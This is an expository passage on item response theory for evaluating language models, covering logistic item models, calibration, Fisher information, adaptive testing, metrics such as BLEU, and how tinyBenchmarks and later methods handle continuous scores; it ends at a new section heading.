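# Item response theory for language models, from right-or-wrong items to continuous scores of generated text

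## Item response theory for right-or-wrong tests, and how generated text is scored

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for tests. Each model gives every test-taker a number for ability and every question one or more numbers, chiefly for difficulty, and combines them into the probability of a correct answer. Psychologists and statisticians developed the theory for school and aptitude examinations. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, dates its beginning as a theory of measurement to a 1943 paper by D. N. Lawley of Edinburgh, and credits much of the later work to Frederic Lord of the American Educational Testing Service (ETS). The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed the simplest model, which is named after him. Large testing programmes now use IRT to build tests and to compare people who sat different versions of them. Researchers who evaluate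 language models have adopted it for much the same reasons.

In item response theory, an item is one unit of a test, such as a question, a sentence to translate or a document to summarise. A respondent is whoever takes the test, here usually a language model.

### What an average leaves out

Item response theory starts with a response matrix, a table with one row per respondent and one column per item. Suppose four language models take parts of a six-item test. In their matrix, 1 marks a correct answer, 0 a wrong one, and a dash an item the model never received.

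| Respondent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | 75% |
| B | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 67% |

A and B tie for first by average score, and C comes last. But A and C gave the same answer to every item they both took, and C's average is 25 points lower only because C also attempted items 5 and 6. D ranks below A, although D got all four of their shared items right and A missed one. B scored 75% on harder items and was the only one to solve item 5.

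Real benchmarks have this problem too. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes the score matrix for LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems. The matrix covers 72 models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of its cells hold a score, because older models have scores for only the first 713 or 880 problems, while newer ones have scores for all of them. The gaps are not random, since newer models also tend to be more capable.

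IRT deals with this by estimating how hard each item is, and then judging each respondent against the items it actually took.

### The one-, two- and three-parameter models

All three standard models for right-or-wrong items use the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The horizontal axis is ability, written θ (theta), and the height of the curve is P, the probability of a correct answer. Each item has its own curve, called the item response curve.

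The Rasch model, or one-parameter logistic model (1PL), describes an item by its difficulty b alone:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. When θ equals b, the respondent has an even chance. A harder item has the same curve, shifted to the right. (Some writers reserve "Rasch" for the version with slope fixed at 1 and use "1PL" when the items share some other common slope.)

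The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination a, which sets how steeply the curve rises:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When a is large, respondents whose ability is just below b mostly fail, and those just above it mostly succeed. The curve is almost flat when a is near zero, so an examiner learns almost nothing about ability from the answer.

The three-parameter logistic model (3PL) adds a floor c for lucky guesses:

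P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a respondent who guesses at random is right about a quarter of the time, so c should be near 0.25. Such a floor makes little sense for free-form answers such as translations, because a guess is unlikely to be correct.

When the discrimination is a = 1, a respondent of ability θ = 1 has a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73, of correctly answering an item of difficulty b = 0. For an item of difficulty b = 2, the probability is 0.27. Doubling the discrimination to a = 2 widens the gap between the two probabilities, to 0.88 and 0.12. Keeping a = 1 and adding a guessing floor of 0.25 raises them to 0.80 and 0.45.

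The arithmetic is simpler in logits. The logit of a probability P is log(P / (1 − P)), which maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. In the two-parameter model, the logit of the probability of a correct answer is a(θ − b), which is linear in ability θ. For the respondent above, this logit is +1 on the easy item and −1 on the hard one.

Two differences in notation make studies harder to compare. Some studies use aθ − b for the logit instead of a(θ − b). The curves are the same, but the ability that gives an even chance of a correct answer is then b/a, so b no longer means difficulty in the sense used here. Some software also multiplies the logit by 1.7, which makes its discriminations smaller by that factor. This constant goes back to Birnbaum's *Some Latent Trait Models* (1968), the source of the logistic model, which used it to keep the curve within 0.01 of the normal distribution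 curve that earlier theorists had used.

There is good evidence that items differ in discrimination, contrary to Rasch's model, at least on multiple-choice paper tests. Birnbaum looked at five ETS language tests taken by 3,805 people and computed how strongly each item correlated with the total score. The correlations varied about five times more than sampling error would produce. Even after he set aside the top and bottom 5% of items, they ranged from about 0.31 to 0.67. The case for a guessing parameter is weaker. Livingston (2020), in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, an ETS introduction for non-mathematicians, notes that the three-parameter model needs even more data than the two-parameter model and usually gives very similar results.

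### Calibration and scoring

Calibration means estimating the item parameters from the answers of respondents already tested. Item difficulties are easy to estimate once abilities are known, and vice versa, but initially neither is known. The classic procedure starts with rough ability estimates from the raw scores. It then finds the item parameters that make the observed answers most probable, re-estimates the abilities with those parameters held fixed, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

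Baker applies this to a small matrix of 16 people and 10 items under the Rasch model. One person answered every item correctly and must be removed, because a higher θ always makes a perfect score more probable, so no finite ability fits it best. (A score of zero has no finite estimate either, nor does an item that everybody or nobody gets right.) The item difficulties estimated from the remaining answers range from b = −2.37 to b = 2.06. People with one correct answer get an ability of −2.37, those with two get −1.50, those with four −0.42 and those with five 0.02. One more correct answer therefore raises the ability estimate by 0.87 at the bottom of the scale but by only 0.44 near the middle, although it raises the percentage correct by the same amount in both places.

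Once the items have parameters, scoring a new respondent is a smaller problem. The usual estimate is again the most probable one, the θ at which the observed answers would be likeliest. Write u for an answer, 1 or 0. Starting from any guess, the procedure adds the correction

Σ a(u − P) / Σ a²P(1 − P)

and repeats. The top of the fraction compares what the respondent did with what the model predicted at the current guess. Baker works through three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1 and discriminations 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8. The respondent gets the first right, the second wrong and the third right. From a starting guess of 1.0 the estimate moves to 0.227, then to 0.324, and settles at 0.325.

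In the two-parameter model, the answers affect the ability estimate only through Σ au, the sum of correct answers weighted by discrimination, so two respondents with the same number right can receive different abilities. Birnbaum gives an extreme case of four items with discriminations 100, 100, 1 and 1. The first two items determine nearly the whole ranking, and the other two only break ties. In the Rasch model every weight is 1, so the number of correct answers contains all the information the data hold about ability. *Models*, a companion chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, argues that anyone who reports only average accuracy for AI systems is implicitly assuming the Rasch model and should test whether it fits. Even if it does, the average is safe only when all respondents took the same items.

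Livingston puts the minimum that most experts would accept for calibration at 150 answers per item for the one-parameter model and 250 for the two-parameter model, and adds that many would want more. Unlike school tests, language-model benchmarks have few respondents and many items. In Stanford AIMS Lab's inventory, the matrix for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge benchmark, has 48 models and 12,257 questions. The largest number of models for any knowledge or coding benchmark in the inventory is 195. Discriminations estimated from a few dozen models are therefore somewhat suspect, although Livingston's thresholds are rules of thumb from human testing, and Bayesian methods can stabilize estimates from small samples by pulling extreme values toward the average.

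### A scale without a natural zero or unit

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each gap θ − b unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. The predicted probabilities stay the same in both cases, so these versions fit any data equally well, and the analyst has to choose one. A common choice sets the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1; another sets the average item difficulty to 0.

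Because of this convention, abilities from two separate calibrations are not comparable until something links them. Baker gives the same 16 people an easy test, a hard test and one matched to their level, and calibrates each separately with the average difficulty at zero. Their mean estimated abilities are 0.44, −0.11 and 0.06, respectively. One person's estimate is −0.42 on the matched test and 1.02 on the easy one, although their ability did not change. Most of the difference comes from where each calibration puts its zero, but small samples and dropped respondents also contribute.

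The link can be shared items or shared respondents, and it can be indirect. In Livingston's example, nobody takes both items 11–20 and items 21–30, but both sets of items end up on one scale because some people took items 1–10 with items 11–20 and others took items 1–10 with items 21–30. In the small matrix above, items 3 and 4 connect A with B, and C and D connect everything.

So a model at θ = 2 is not twice as able as one at θ = 1. Differences in θ are safer to interpret than ratios. Under the Rasch model, a difference of 1 between two respondents is one logit on every item. Under the two-parameter model, it is *a* logits, where *a* is the item's discrimination and varies from item to item. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore regards the unit of a two-parameter scale as partly stipulated.

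### Information and adaptive testing

An item that a respondent is sure to pass, or sure to fail, reveals little. Fisher information puts a number on this: it is how much one response narrows the estimate of ability. In general it equals the squared slope of the expected score, divided by the variance of the score at that ability. For a right-or-wrong item in the two-parameter model the slope is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so the information is

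I = a²P(1 − P)

An item's information peaks at a²/4, when its difficulty equals the respondent's ability and P is therefore one half. For a respondent at θ = 1, with a = 1, an item at b = 1 provides information of 0.25, and items at b = 0 and b = 2 provide 0.20 each. An item at b = 4 provides less than 0.05, so it would take more than five such items to provide as much information as the one at b = 1.

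Discrimination, a, enters the information formula squared and also sets how fast the information falls on either side of the peak. Baker tabulates an item with b = 1 and a = 1.5, whose information is 0.56 at θ = 1, 0.34 one unit away, and nearly zero at θ = −2. Guessing lowers the information because a correct answer might be luck. With a floor of c = 0.2, the same item has information 0.14 at θ = 0 instead of 0.34.

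Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total. In the three-item example, the total is 0.66, so the standard error is 1.23, which is large on a scale where most respondents fall between −3 and 3. If every item had a = 1 and a difficulty equal to the respondent's ability, the standard error for n items would be 2/√n, which is 0.5 after 16 items and 0.2 after 100.

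Adaptive testing puts this to use. Given a bank of calibrated items on one scale, the procedure is a loop:

1. Start with a provisional ability, often the average of the earlier respondents.
2. Find the unused item with the most information at that ability, and give it to the respondent.
3. Re-estimate ability from all the answers so far.
4. Stop if the standard error is small enough or the budget has run out. Otherwise go back to step 2.

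Suppose every item has a = 1 and the loop starts at θ = 0. The respondent gets an item at b = 0 right. A single correct answer gives no finite best estimate of ability, so the procedure takes a fixed step up (or relies on a prior distribution for ability) and selects an item at b = 1, which the respondent gets wrong. The best estimate is now 0.5, with a standard error of 1.46. The next item is at b = 0.5, and a correct answer moves the estimate to 1.2 and the standard error to 1.25. The steps shrink as the answers accumulate, and very few of the items are far too easy or far too hard for the respondent.

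This is attractive for language models because each answer takes computing time and sometimes a human rater's time as well. The weak point is step 2, which favors items with large estimates of a, because some of those estimates are large by chance. With a smaller calibration sample, this happens more often, and the reported standard error understates the true error by more.

### Four assumptions

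Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory*, a methods guide, lists four assumptions behind these models.

The first assumption is that the test measures one dimension, so that a single θ accounts for a respondent's chances on every item. Livingston concedes that real tests rarely meet this assumption exactly (a history test mixes government, technology and the arts) but argues that meeting it approximately is often enough. For language models, the clearest violation occurs when one model beats another at mathematics but loses to it at coding. No single ranking is then right for both kinds of item, and θ becomes an average over the benchmark's particular mix of items. In agent benchmarks, the respondent is also more than a language model. It includes the software that lets the model act, so θ describes the combination.

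Local independence means that, once ability is fixed, the answers to different items are statistically independent. Questions about the same reading passage can violate this assumption, and so can items that share a prompt template. Suppose a model misreads a passage and misses all five questions about it. The formulas above would still count five separate pieces of information, making the standard error too small.

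The third assumption is that the curve rises, so more ability never lowers the chance of success. An item that violates this assumption is often faulty. In work described by Stanford AIMS Lab, Truong and colleagues searched nine benchmarks, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, for questions that correlate negatively with the rest of the test. On the benchmark where the search worked best, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were invalid, with faults such as wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording and a grader that rejected "$7.00" because the listed answer was "7".

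Invariance means that the item parameters stay the same whichever group of respondents takes the test. The proportion of correct answers can change with the group. An item might be answered correctly by 30% of a weak class and 80% of a strong one. Baker fits one item's curve twice, first to people with abilities between −3 and −1 and then to people between 1 and 3. Both fits give b = −0.39 and a = 1.27 because the two groups cover different stretches of the same curve. These data are simulated, so the agreement is built in. With real respondents, invariance is a hypothesis, and Baker warns that it fails if the item measures something different in the second group. A calibrated item bank, including one used for adaptive testing, depends on invariance because its item parameters are estimated from one set of respondents and used to score another.

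### How generated text gets a number

Some continuous scores are still built from right-or-wrong answers. A language model, unlike a pupil, can take the same item many times without remembering it, and Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the share of correct answers then estimates P directly. A pass rate of 0.7 on a programming problem, for example, is a continuous score calculated from attempts that each passed or failed.

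Translations and summaries are instead scored with a metric, a rule that turns a generated text into a number. The common metrics fall into three groups.

The oldest metrics count shared words. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced for machine translation in 2002, compares the output with one or more reference translations written by people. It computes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. ROUGE, introduced in 2004, is usually used for summaries. It began as a measure of recall, the share of the reference's words or word runs that appear in the output, though many papers now report a combination of recall and precision. One variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts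 in the same order, with gaps allowed.

BLEU can score a wrong translation above a correct one. Suppose the reference is "the ferry leaves the island at noon" and one system writes "the boat leaves the island at midday". Five of its seven words match the reference, as do three of its six word pairs, two of its five sequences of three words and one of its four sequences of four words. The geometric mean of these fractions gives a BLEU score of 0.43. A second system writes "the ferry leaves the island at midnight", which gets the departure time wrong but scores 0.81 because only the last word differs from the reference.

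BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, with the counts pooled over many sentences. IRT requires a score for each item, and BLEU is erratic on a single sentence. If no run of four words matches, the geometric mean is zero, unless the software adds a small correction to the counts.

Metrics of the second kind replace exact matches with learned similarity. BERTScore passes the output and the reference through a pretrained language model, which represents each word (or piece of a word) as a vector that depends on its context. It then pairs each word in either text with the most similar word in the other, and averages the similarities in each direction. Pairing "boat" with "ferry" therefore gets most of the score of an exact match. COMET, a neural network trained on human quality judgements of translations, uses the source sentence, the output and usually a reference to predict the rating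 that a person would give.

The third option is to ask for a rating directly. People may score a translation from 0 to 100, rate a summary from 1 to 5 for coherence or accuracy, or mark individual errors and deduct points for each. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do the same job at lower cost. Stanford AIMS Lab's inventory includes UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated responses from 17 models on a scale from 1 to 10, across 63,966 prompts. Raters of both kinds differ in severity, meaning how low they mark work of a given quality, and some item response models also estimate severity.

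None of these scores is based on a correct answer. A multiple-choice question has a key and a program passes or fails its tests, but a sentence has many good translations, and the reference is just the one that a particular translator wrote. A metric of the first two kinds usually measures closeness to that reference or predicts an opinion, while a rating records an opinion. An output can therefore score below 1 without containing a mistake.

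There is no natural pass mark either. With a BLEU threshold of 0.4, both ferry sentences pass. At 0.5 only the one with the wrong time passes, and at 0.85 neither does. The same problem arises outside text. Stanford AIMS Lab distributes the results of MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, as four different response matrices: raw competition scores, a continuous score, a binary score, and whether the entry beat the median. A threshold also does not carry over between metrics, since a good value for BLEU would be a poor one for BERTScore, whose raw values bunch near the top of the scale.

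Continuous scores cause two problems for the models above. First, difficulty is the ability at which the expected score is one half, which for a right-or-wrong item is where success becomes more likely than failure. A BLEU score of one half marks no such change, so difficulty needs another interpretation. Second, the average score no longer determines the variance. A right-or-wrong item with an expected score of 0.7 must have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but a continuous score between 0 and 1 with the same average can have almost any variance below that. A model for continuous scores therefore needs another way to determine the variance before it can compute information.

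### Comparing two rankings with Kendall's τ

Since the scales are so arbitrary, researchers often ask only whether two methods put the systems in the same order. Kendall's τ (tau) measures this. Take every pair of systems. A pair is concordant if both rankings agree on which of the two is better, and discordant if they disagree. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and when there are no ties

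τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. Suppose human raters order four systems as A, B, C, D and a metric orders them as A, C, B, D. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The share of pairs in agreement is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs.

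τ is coarse when it is computed from only a few systems. Five systems form only ten pairs, so swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes τ by 0.2. τ also doesn't depend on the size of the gaps between scores, so swapping two neighbours with nearly equal scores changes τ as much as swapping two whose scores are far apart. When some systems tie, researchers commonly use τ-b, a variant that adjusts the denominator for the tied pairs.

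## How tinyBenchmarks turns continuous scores into passes and fails

The simplest way to apply item response theory to a continuous score is to choose a threshold, count every score at or above it as a pass, and fit a model for right-or-wrong items. tinyBenchmarks, a set of shortened language-model benchmarks released in 2024, does this. It builds on earlier work on right-or-wrong items.

### From crowdworkers to leaderboards

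*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (2016) describes a test of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Lalor, Wu and Yu drew 180 sentence pairs from an existing dataset. All five original annotators had agreed on the label for half of the pairs, and four of the five had agreed for the other half. Nearly 1,000 crowdworkers then labelled each half, about four times the 250 answers per item that Livingston gives as a minimum for the two-parameter model.

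Lalor and colleagues removed pairs that fitted the model badly or hardly separated strong annotators from weak ones, leaving 124. They removed all 30 of the harder entailment pairs because no version of the model produced a sensible fit to the answers. The finished scale therefore covers only the part of the task that the model can describe.

Lalor and colleagues used it to score a neural network trained on the same dataset. The network labelled 96.5% of the easier entailment pairs correctly, but its ability was only −0.13, at the 45th percentile of the crowdworkers, because they found those pairs easy too. It labelled fewer of the harder contradiction pairs correctly, 78.9%, but its ability on them was 1.78, at the 96th percentile. They concluded that high accuracy does not necessarily mean high ability relative to people.

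In *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) treated 161 systems on the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, as respondents to its 11,873 questions. They repeatedly drew two separate samples of questions, ranked the systems on each, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ. Rankings by estimated ability agreed better than rankings by accuracy, and the advantage was largest when the samples were small.

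The gain in reliability disappears when all the questions are used. The accuracy rankings on the development set and the test set then correlate at τ = 0.953, and the ability rankings at 0.950. Rodriguez and colleagues call the gain modest, and it applies to short tests.

One of their questions also shows how much information a right-or-wrong score can lose. It asks what reform followed the Nice Treaty, and the official answer is a clause of about twenty words. Only one system in 161 reproduced that clause exactly, so the average exact-match score is 0.006. The average F1 score, which gives credit for shared words, is 0.55. An item response model fitted to the exact matches assigns this question a very high difficulty, though most systems had evidently found roughly the right passage.

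### How a hundred items stand in for thousands

Testing one language model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford, could cost more than $10,000 in 2022. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from a small part of it. They used four benchmarks: the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has six sections (they call them scenarios); MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that is also one of those six; HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM with ten scenarios; and AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline.

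| Benchmark | Items | Language models with scores | Items in the tiny version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | about 29,000 | 395 | 600 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 395 | 100 |
| HELM Lite | about 10,000 | 30 | 1,000 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | 100 | 100 |

The method begins with a two-parameter model in which ability has several dimensions. Each language model has abilities θ₁, θ₂ and so on, each item has a discrimination for every dimension, and the logit of a correct answer is

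a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … − β

With several ability dimensions, a language model can be strong on one kind of item and weak on another. Maia Polo and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions and kept the number that best predicted answers they had held back. The formula uses the aθ − b notation, so the intercept β is not itself a difficulty.

To choose the items, tinyBenchmarks then uses a clustering algorithm to sort each scenario's items into 100 groups with similar discriminations and intercepts. The item nearest the centre of each group becomes an anchor point, weighted in proportion to the size of its group. If a group holds 3% of the scenario's items, its anchor contributes 3% of the estimated score.

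Clustering can also group items by which language models got them right. This worked well on ordinary models, but when Maia Polo and colleagues tested it on 40 models specialized for fields such as code, biology or finance, its errors grew, while the errors of anchors based on item parameters barely changed.

A correction then uses the item response model a second time. It estimates the new language model's abilities from its answers to the anchors, then uses them to predict its chance of answering each remaining item correctly. Suppose a scenario has 1,000 items, the language model gets 70 of its 100 anchors right, and the predicted average for the other 900 is 0.64. The predicted score for the whole scenario is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.64, or 0.646.

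This prediction varies little from sample to sample, but it is biased if the item response model is wrong. The weighted score on the anchors has the opposite weakness, since it has little bias but is noisy. The final estimate mixes the two, giving the anchor score the weight

λ = B² / (σ²/4n + B²)

Here n is the number of anchors, σ² is the variance of the item scores, and B is the typical error of the item response model's predictions on held-out language models. The 4 reflects a guess that anchors are half as noisy as randomly chosen items. With σ² = 0.21, n = 100 and B = 0.03, λ is 0.63. If the weighted anchor score is 0.69 and the item response model predicts 0.646, the final estimate is 0.63 × 0.69 + 0.37 × 0.646, or 0.674. With a more accurate item response model (B = 0.01), λ would fall to 0.16 and the prediction would get most of the weight.

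With 100 items per scenario, tinyBenchmarks estimates a model's score with an average error of about 2 percentage points across the four benchmarks. On MMLU, the average error is 1.9 points for language models newer than any used in calibration. When the models were split at random, only one of the 99 test models had an MMLU estimate off by more than 4 points. To do as well, random sampling needed 200 items per scenario on AlpacaEval, 400 on the Open LLM Leaderboard and more than 400 on MMLU.

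These results are good enough for a rough score but less useful for deciding which of two similar models is better, because many of the gaps on a crowded leaderboard are smaller than an average error of 2 points.

### Where the threshold lies

Much of this testing used right-or-wrong items, but some scenarios in HELM Lite have continuous scores such as F1, and AlpacaEval 2.0 records a degree of preference between 0 and 1. tinyBenchmarks converts each of these scores Y to a pass if Y ≥ c and a fail otherwise. It sets the threshold c separately for each scenario, so that the number of passes across all the scenario's items and all the calibration models is as close as possible to the sum of the scores.

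For example, the ten scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.65 add up to 3, so three should pass. With a threshold of 0.40, the scores 0.40, 0.55 and 0.65 pass, and the pass rate equals the average score of 30%.

A later paper on choosing items for human evaluation, *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025), mistakenly gives the tinyBenchmarks threshold as 0.5. In the example, that threshold would pass only two scores and understate the average by a third. It would be useless on a metric like BERTScore. If scores average 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.03, practically every text passes at 0.5, and no item has a finite difficulty. The matching rule puts the threshold near 0.82 (assuming a roughly normal distribution), where 85% pass.

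The rule matches averages only for the whole pool of scores, not for each language model. Suppose one model scores 0.3 on every item, while a second scores 0.6 on half of them and 0 on the rest, so both average 0.3. The threshold that comes closest to matching the total lies above 0.3 and no higher than 0.6, so the first model passes no items and the second passes half. The first model could also improve from 0.1 to 0.3 on every item without changing any of its results.

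*Zipbench* (2026), another method for compressing benchmarks, also turns continuous scores into passes and fails. It rescales F1, ROUGE or BLEU to run from 0 to 1 and picks one threshold per benchmark by matching averages, as tinyBenchmarks does. It uses that threshold for all later evaluations, which keeps old and new results comparable. But as language models improve, more of their scores will lie well above the threshold, where a pass provides little information.

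### What the cut costs

Fisher information lets us calculate the information lost. Suppose a language model's score on an item is normally distributed with mean μ and known standard deviation σ. One score then carries information 1/σ² about μ.

Now keep only whether the score reached the threshold c. Let z = (μ − c)/σ, the distance from the threshold to the expected score in standard deviations. The chance of a pass is Φ(z), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. As μ rises, this chance grows at the rate φ(z)/σ, where φ is the height of that curve. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)). Information is the squared slope divided by the variance, so the share that survives the cut is

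φ(z)² / [Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z))]

At z = 0 this equals 2/π, or 64%. It then falls quickly.

| Distance from threshold to expected score | Information kept | Scores needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 standard deviations | 64% | 1.6 times as many |
| 1 | 44% | 2.3 times |
| 2 | 13% | 7.6 times |
| 3 | 1.5% | 69 times |

Even the best threshold discards over a third of the information in a continuous score, and no single threshold is best for every item. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the threshold is 0.4, an item keeps 64% of its information when the language model's expected score is 0.4, but only 13% when it is 0.2. A fixed set of items will usually include many with expected scores far from the threshold. An adaptive test loses less information because it selects items that the model has an even chance of passing, and the expected scores on those items are close to the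 threshold.

The calculation assumes normally distributed noise, but some metrics are far from normal. F1 on one-word answers is nearly always 0 or 1, so converting it to pass or fail loses almost no information. BLEU and COMET take many intermediate values on long sentences, so the table is a better guide for them. Survey researchers face a similar loss. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey of how accurate people need AI tools to be, estimates that reducing a five-point answer to yes or no often requires a sample 1.5 to 2 times as large.

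A cut can also distort the item parameters. *CurveShift* (2026), a study of progress in AI agents, simulated items with a true discrimination of 1.0, where each score was the share of attempts that succeeded. After a cut at 0.5, the estimated discrimination was 0.49. A model fitted to the uncut shares gave an estimate of 0.83, still too low but much closer. The distortion was worst on hard items, because hardly any respondents pass them and the few passes provide little information about ability.

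If an item's discrimination appears to be 0.49, its peak information is estimated at only about a quarter (0.49²) of the true value, so an adaptive test would tend not to select it. The error can also go the other way. If every respondent made hundreds of attempts at an item, nearly all those with θ above b would pass the cut and nearly all the others would fail, so the curve would look much steeper than it is.

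### When a pass or fail may be enough

Converting continuous scores to passes and fails lets tinyBenchmarks use the two-parameter model, which has decades of theory behind it and can be fitted with free software. The same model can also cover a benchmark that mixes multiple-choice questions with translations, as HELM Lite does. Maia Polo and colleagues call their threshold "a simple and effective fix", which is a fair description for their purpose.

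tinyBenchmarks aims to estimate an average. The matching rule preserves the average over the pool, and errors on individual items partly cancel. The threshold affects which items become anchors and what the item response model predicts for the rest, but as the formula is written, the weighted anchor score still uses the original continuous scores. A language model that scores 0.3 on every item would get 0.3 from that part of the estimate, even though it passes none of them.

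Adding items can also make up for the lost information. If an automatic metric does the scoring and the outputs are easy to generate, using 60% more items may take less effort than a new statistical model. The argument is much weaker when people rate the outputs, or when two systems are close and their ranking matters.

The evidence that converting continuous scores to passes and fails does no harm is weak, however. The average error is about 2 points on HELM Lite and AlpacaEval as well, but Maia Polo and colleagues did not fit a continuous model for comparison, so their results don't show how much better one would have done. HELM Lite also has their smallest pool of language models, with about 27 left for calibration in each round of testing. That is few for an item response model with two or more dimensions, whatever the type of score.

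### Binary methods since tinyBenchmarks

Later work has improved on tinyBenchmarks mostly by finding better uses for right-or-wrong answers. One obstacle is calibration, since every new question has to be given to many language models before its difficulty is known. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) instead predicts the difficulty from the text of the question. The paper calls this amortized calibration, because the work of training one predictor is spread over all later questions.

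The Rasch model was fitted to answers from 172 language models to 217,268 questions in 22 HELM datasets. The measure of fit was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With one ability per language model across all the datasets, the AUC was 0.83 on answers held back from fitting. A separate ability for each dataset raised it to 0.87. Adding discrimination or guessing parameters did not help, probably because there were too few language models to estimate them.

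For amortized calibration, a pretrained language model turns each question, along with a short description of its dataset, into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converts these into a difficulty. The fit was about as good as with difficulties estimated in the ordinary way. Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write new questions of a requested difficulty. The predicted difficulty of its questions missed the target by 0.15 on average, but these predictions came from the same predictor that had guided the training.

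One comparison used a language model's answers to 50 questions to predict its answers to 50 others. The Rasch model reached an AUC of 0.78 and the average score only 0.5. The average assigns a given model the same chance of success on every question, so it cannot tell easy questions from hard ones. The result shows that difficulty helps to predict individual answers, but it does not show that the average is a poor summary of the model.

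In simulations with 200 artificial respondents, adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection to reach a reliability of 95%, and 86% fewer on the best dataset. A reliability of 95% means that error accounts for 5% of the variance in the estimated abilities. The reduction relative to random selection is easier to believe than some of the absolute numbers. On AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, adaptive testing reportedly reached 95% with 31 questions. A Rasch item provides information of at most 0.25, so 31 of them provide at most 7.75. For abilities with a standard deviation of 1, as in the simulation, that maximum should give a reliability of about 89%.

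Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tested adaptive selection on real language models during training. They calibrated a two-parameter item response model for each of the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks, using the answers of 102 language models. They then tested six other language models, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, gave every version an adaptive test, so early versions got easy items and later ones got harder items.

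They compared methods on two measures. Rank distance is the average gap between a language model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that is meant to test the same capability. Total variation is roughly the sum of all the ups and downs in the training curve, divided by the net change from start to finish. A curve that rises steadily scores about 1. These are the results with 100 items per benchmark:

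| Method | Rank distance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, scored by accuracy | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, scored by ability | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance comes from scoring by ability, and most of the drop in variation comes from adaptive selection. tinyBenchmarks does nearly as well as Fluid Benchmarking on rank distance, but its curves are noisier than those from random items. This noise is a serious drawback for anyone checking whether the last week of training helped. It matters less for a single test of a finished model, the main use Maia Polo and colleagues had in mind.

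Adaptive selection also avoids faulty questions, which tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while a set chosen by Fluid Benchmarking contained 0.01. Tests can also vary in length. In one run, Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the same procedure for safety tests.

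Hofmann and colleagues point out that items none of the calibration models solved all receive about the same maximum difficulty, so these items cannot separate newer and stronger models until someone recalibrates them. Thresholding continuous scores creates more such items. If every calibration model scores between 0.10 and 0.35 on a translation, a cutoff of 0.4 turns every score into a failure, although the original scores put the models in a clear order.

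Fluid Benchmarking used only items scored as right or wrong. Truong and colleagues also used only answers that a grader could mark right or wrong, and left other kinds of score to future work. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) has since extended adaptive testing to continuous scores, and other studies drop the threshold by modelling the logit of the score as normally distributed.

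## A beta distribution for code-generation scores between 0 and 1

Psychologists developed item response models for continuous answers decades before anyone needed to score a language model, using them for questionnaires in which people mark a point on a line. Two of these models led to β³-IRT, which researchers applied to generated code in 2024.

### Marks on a line

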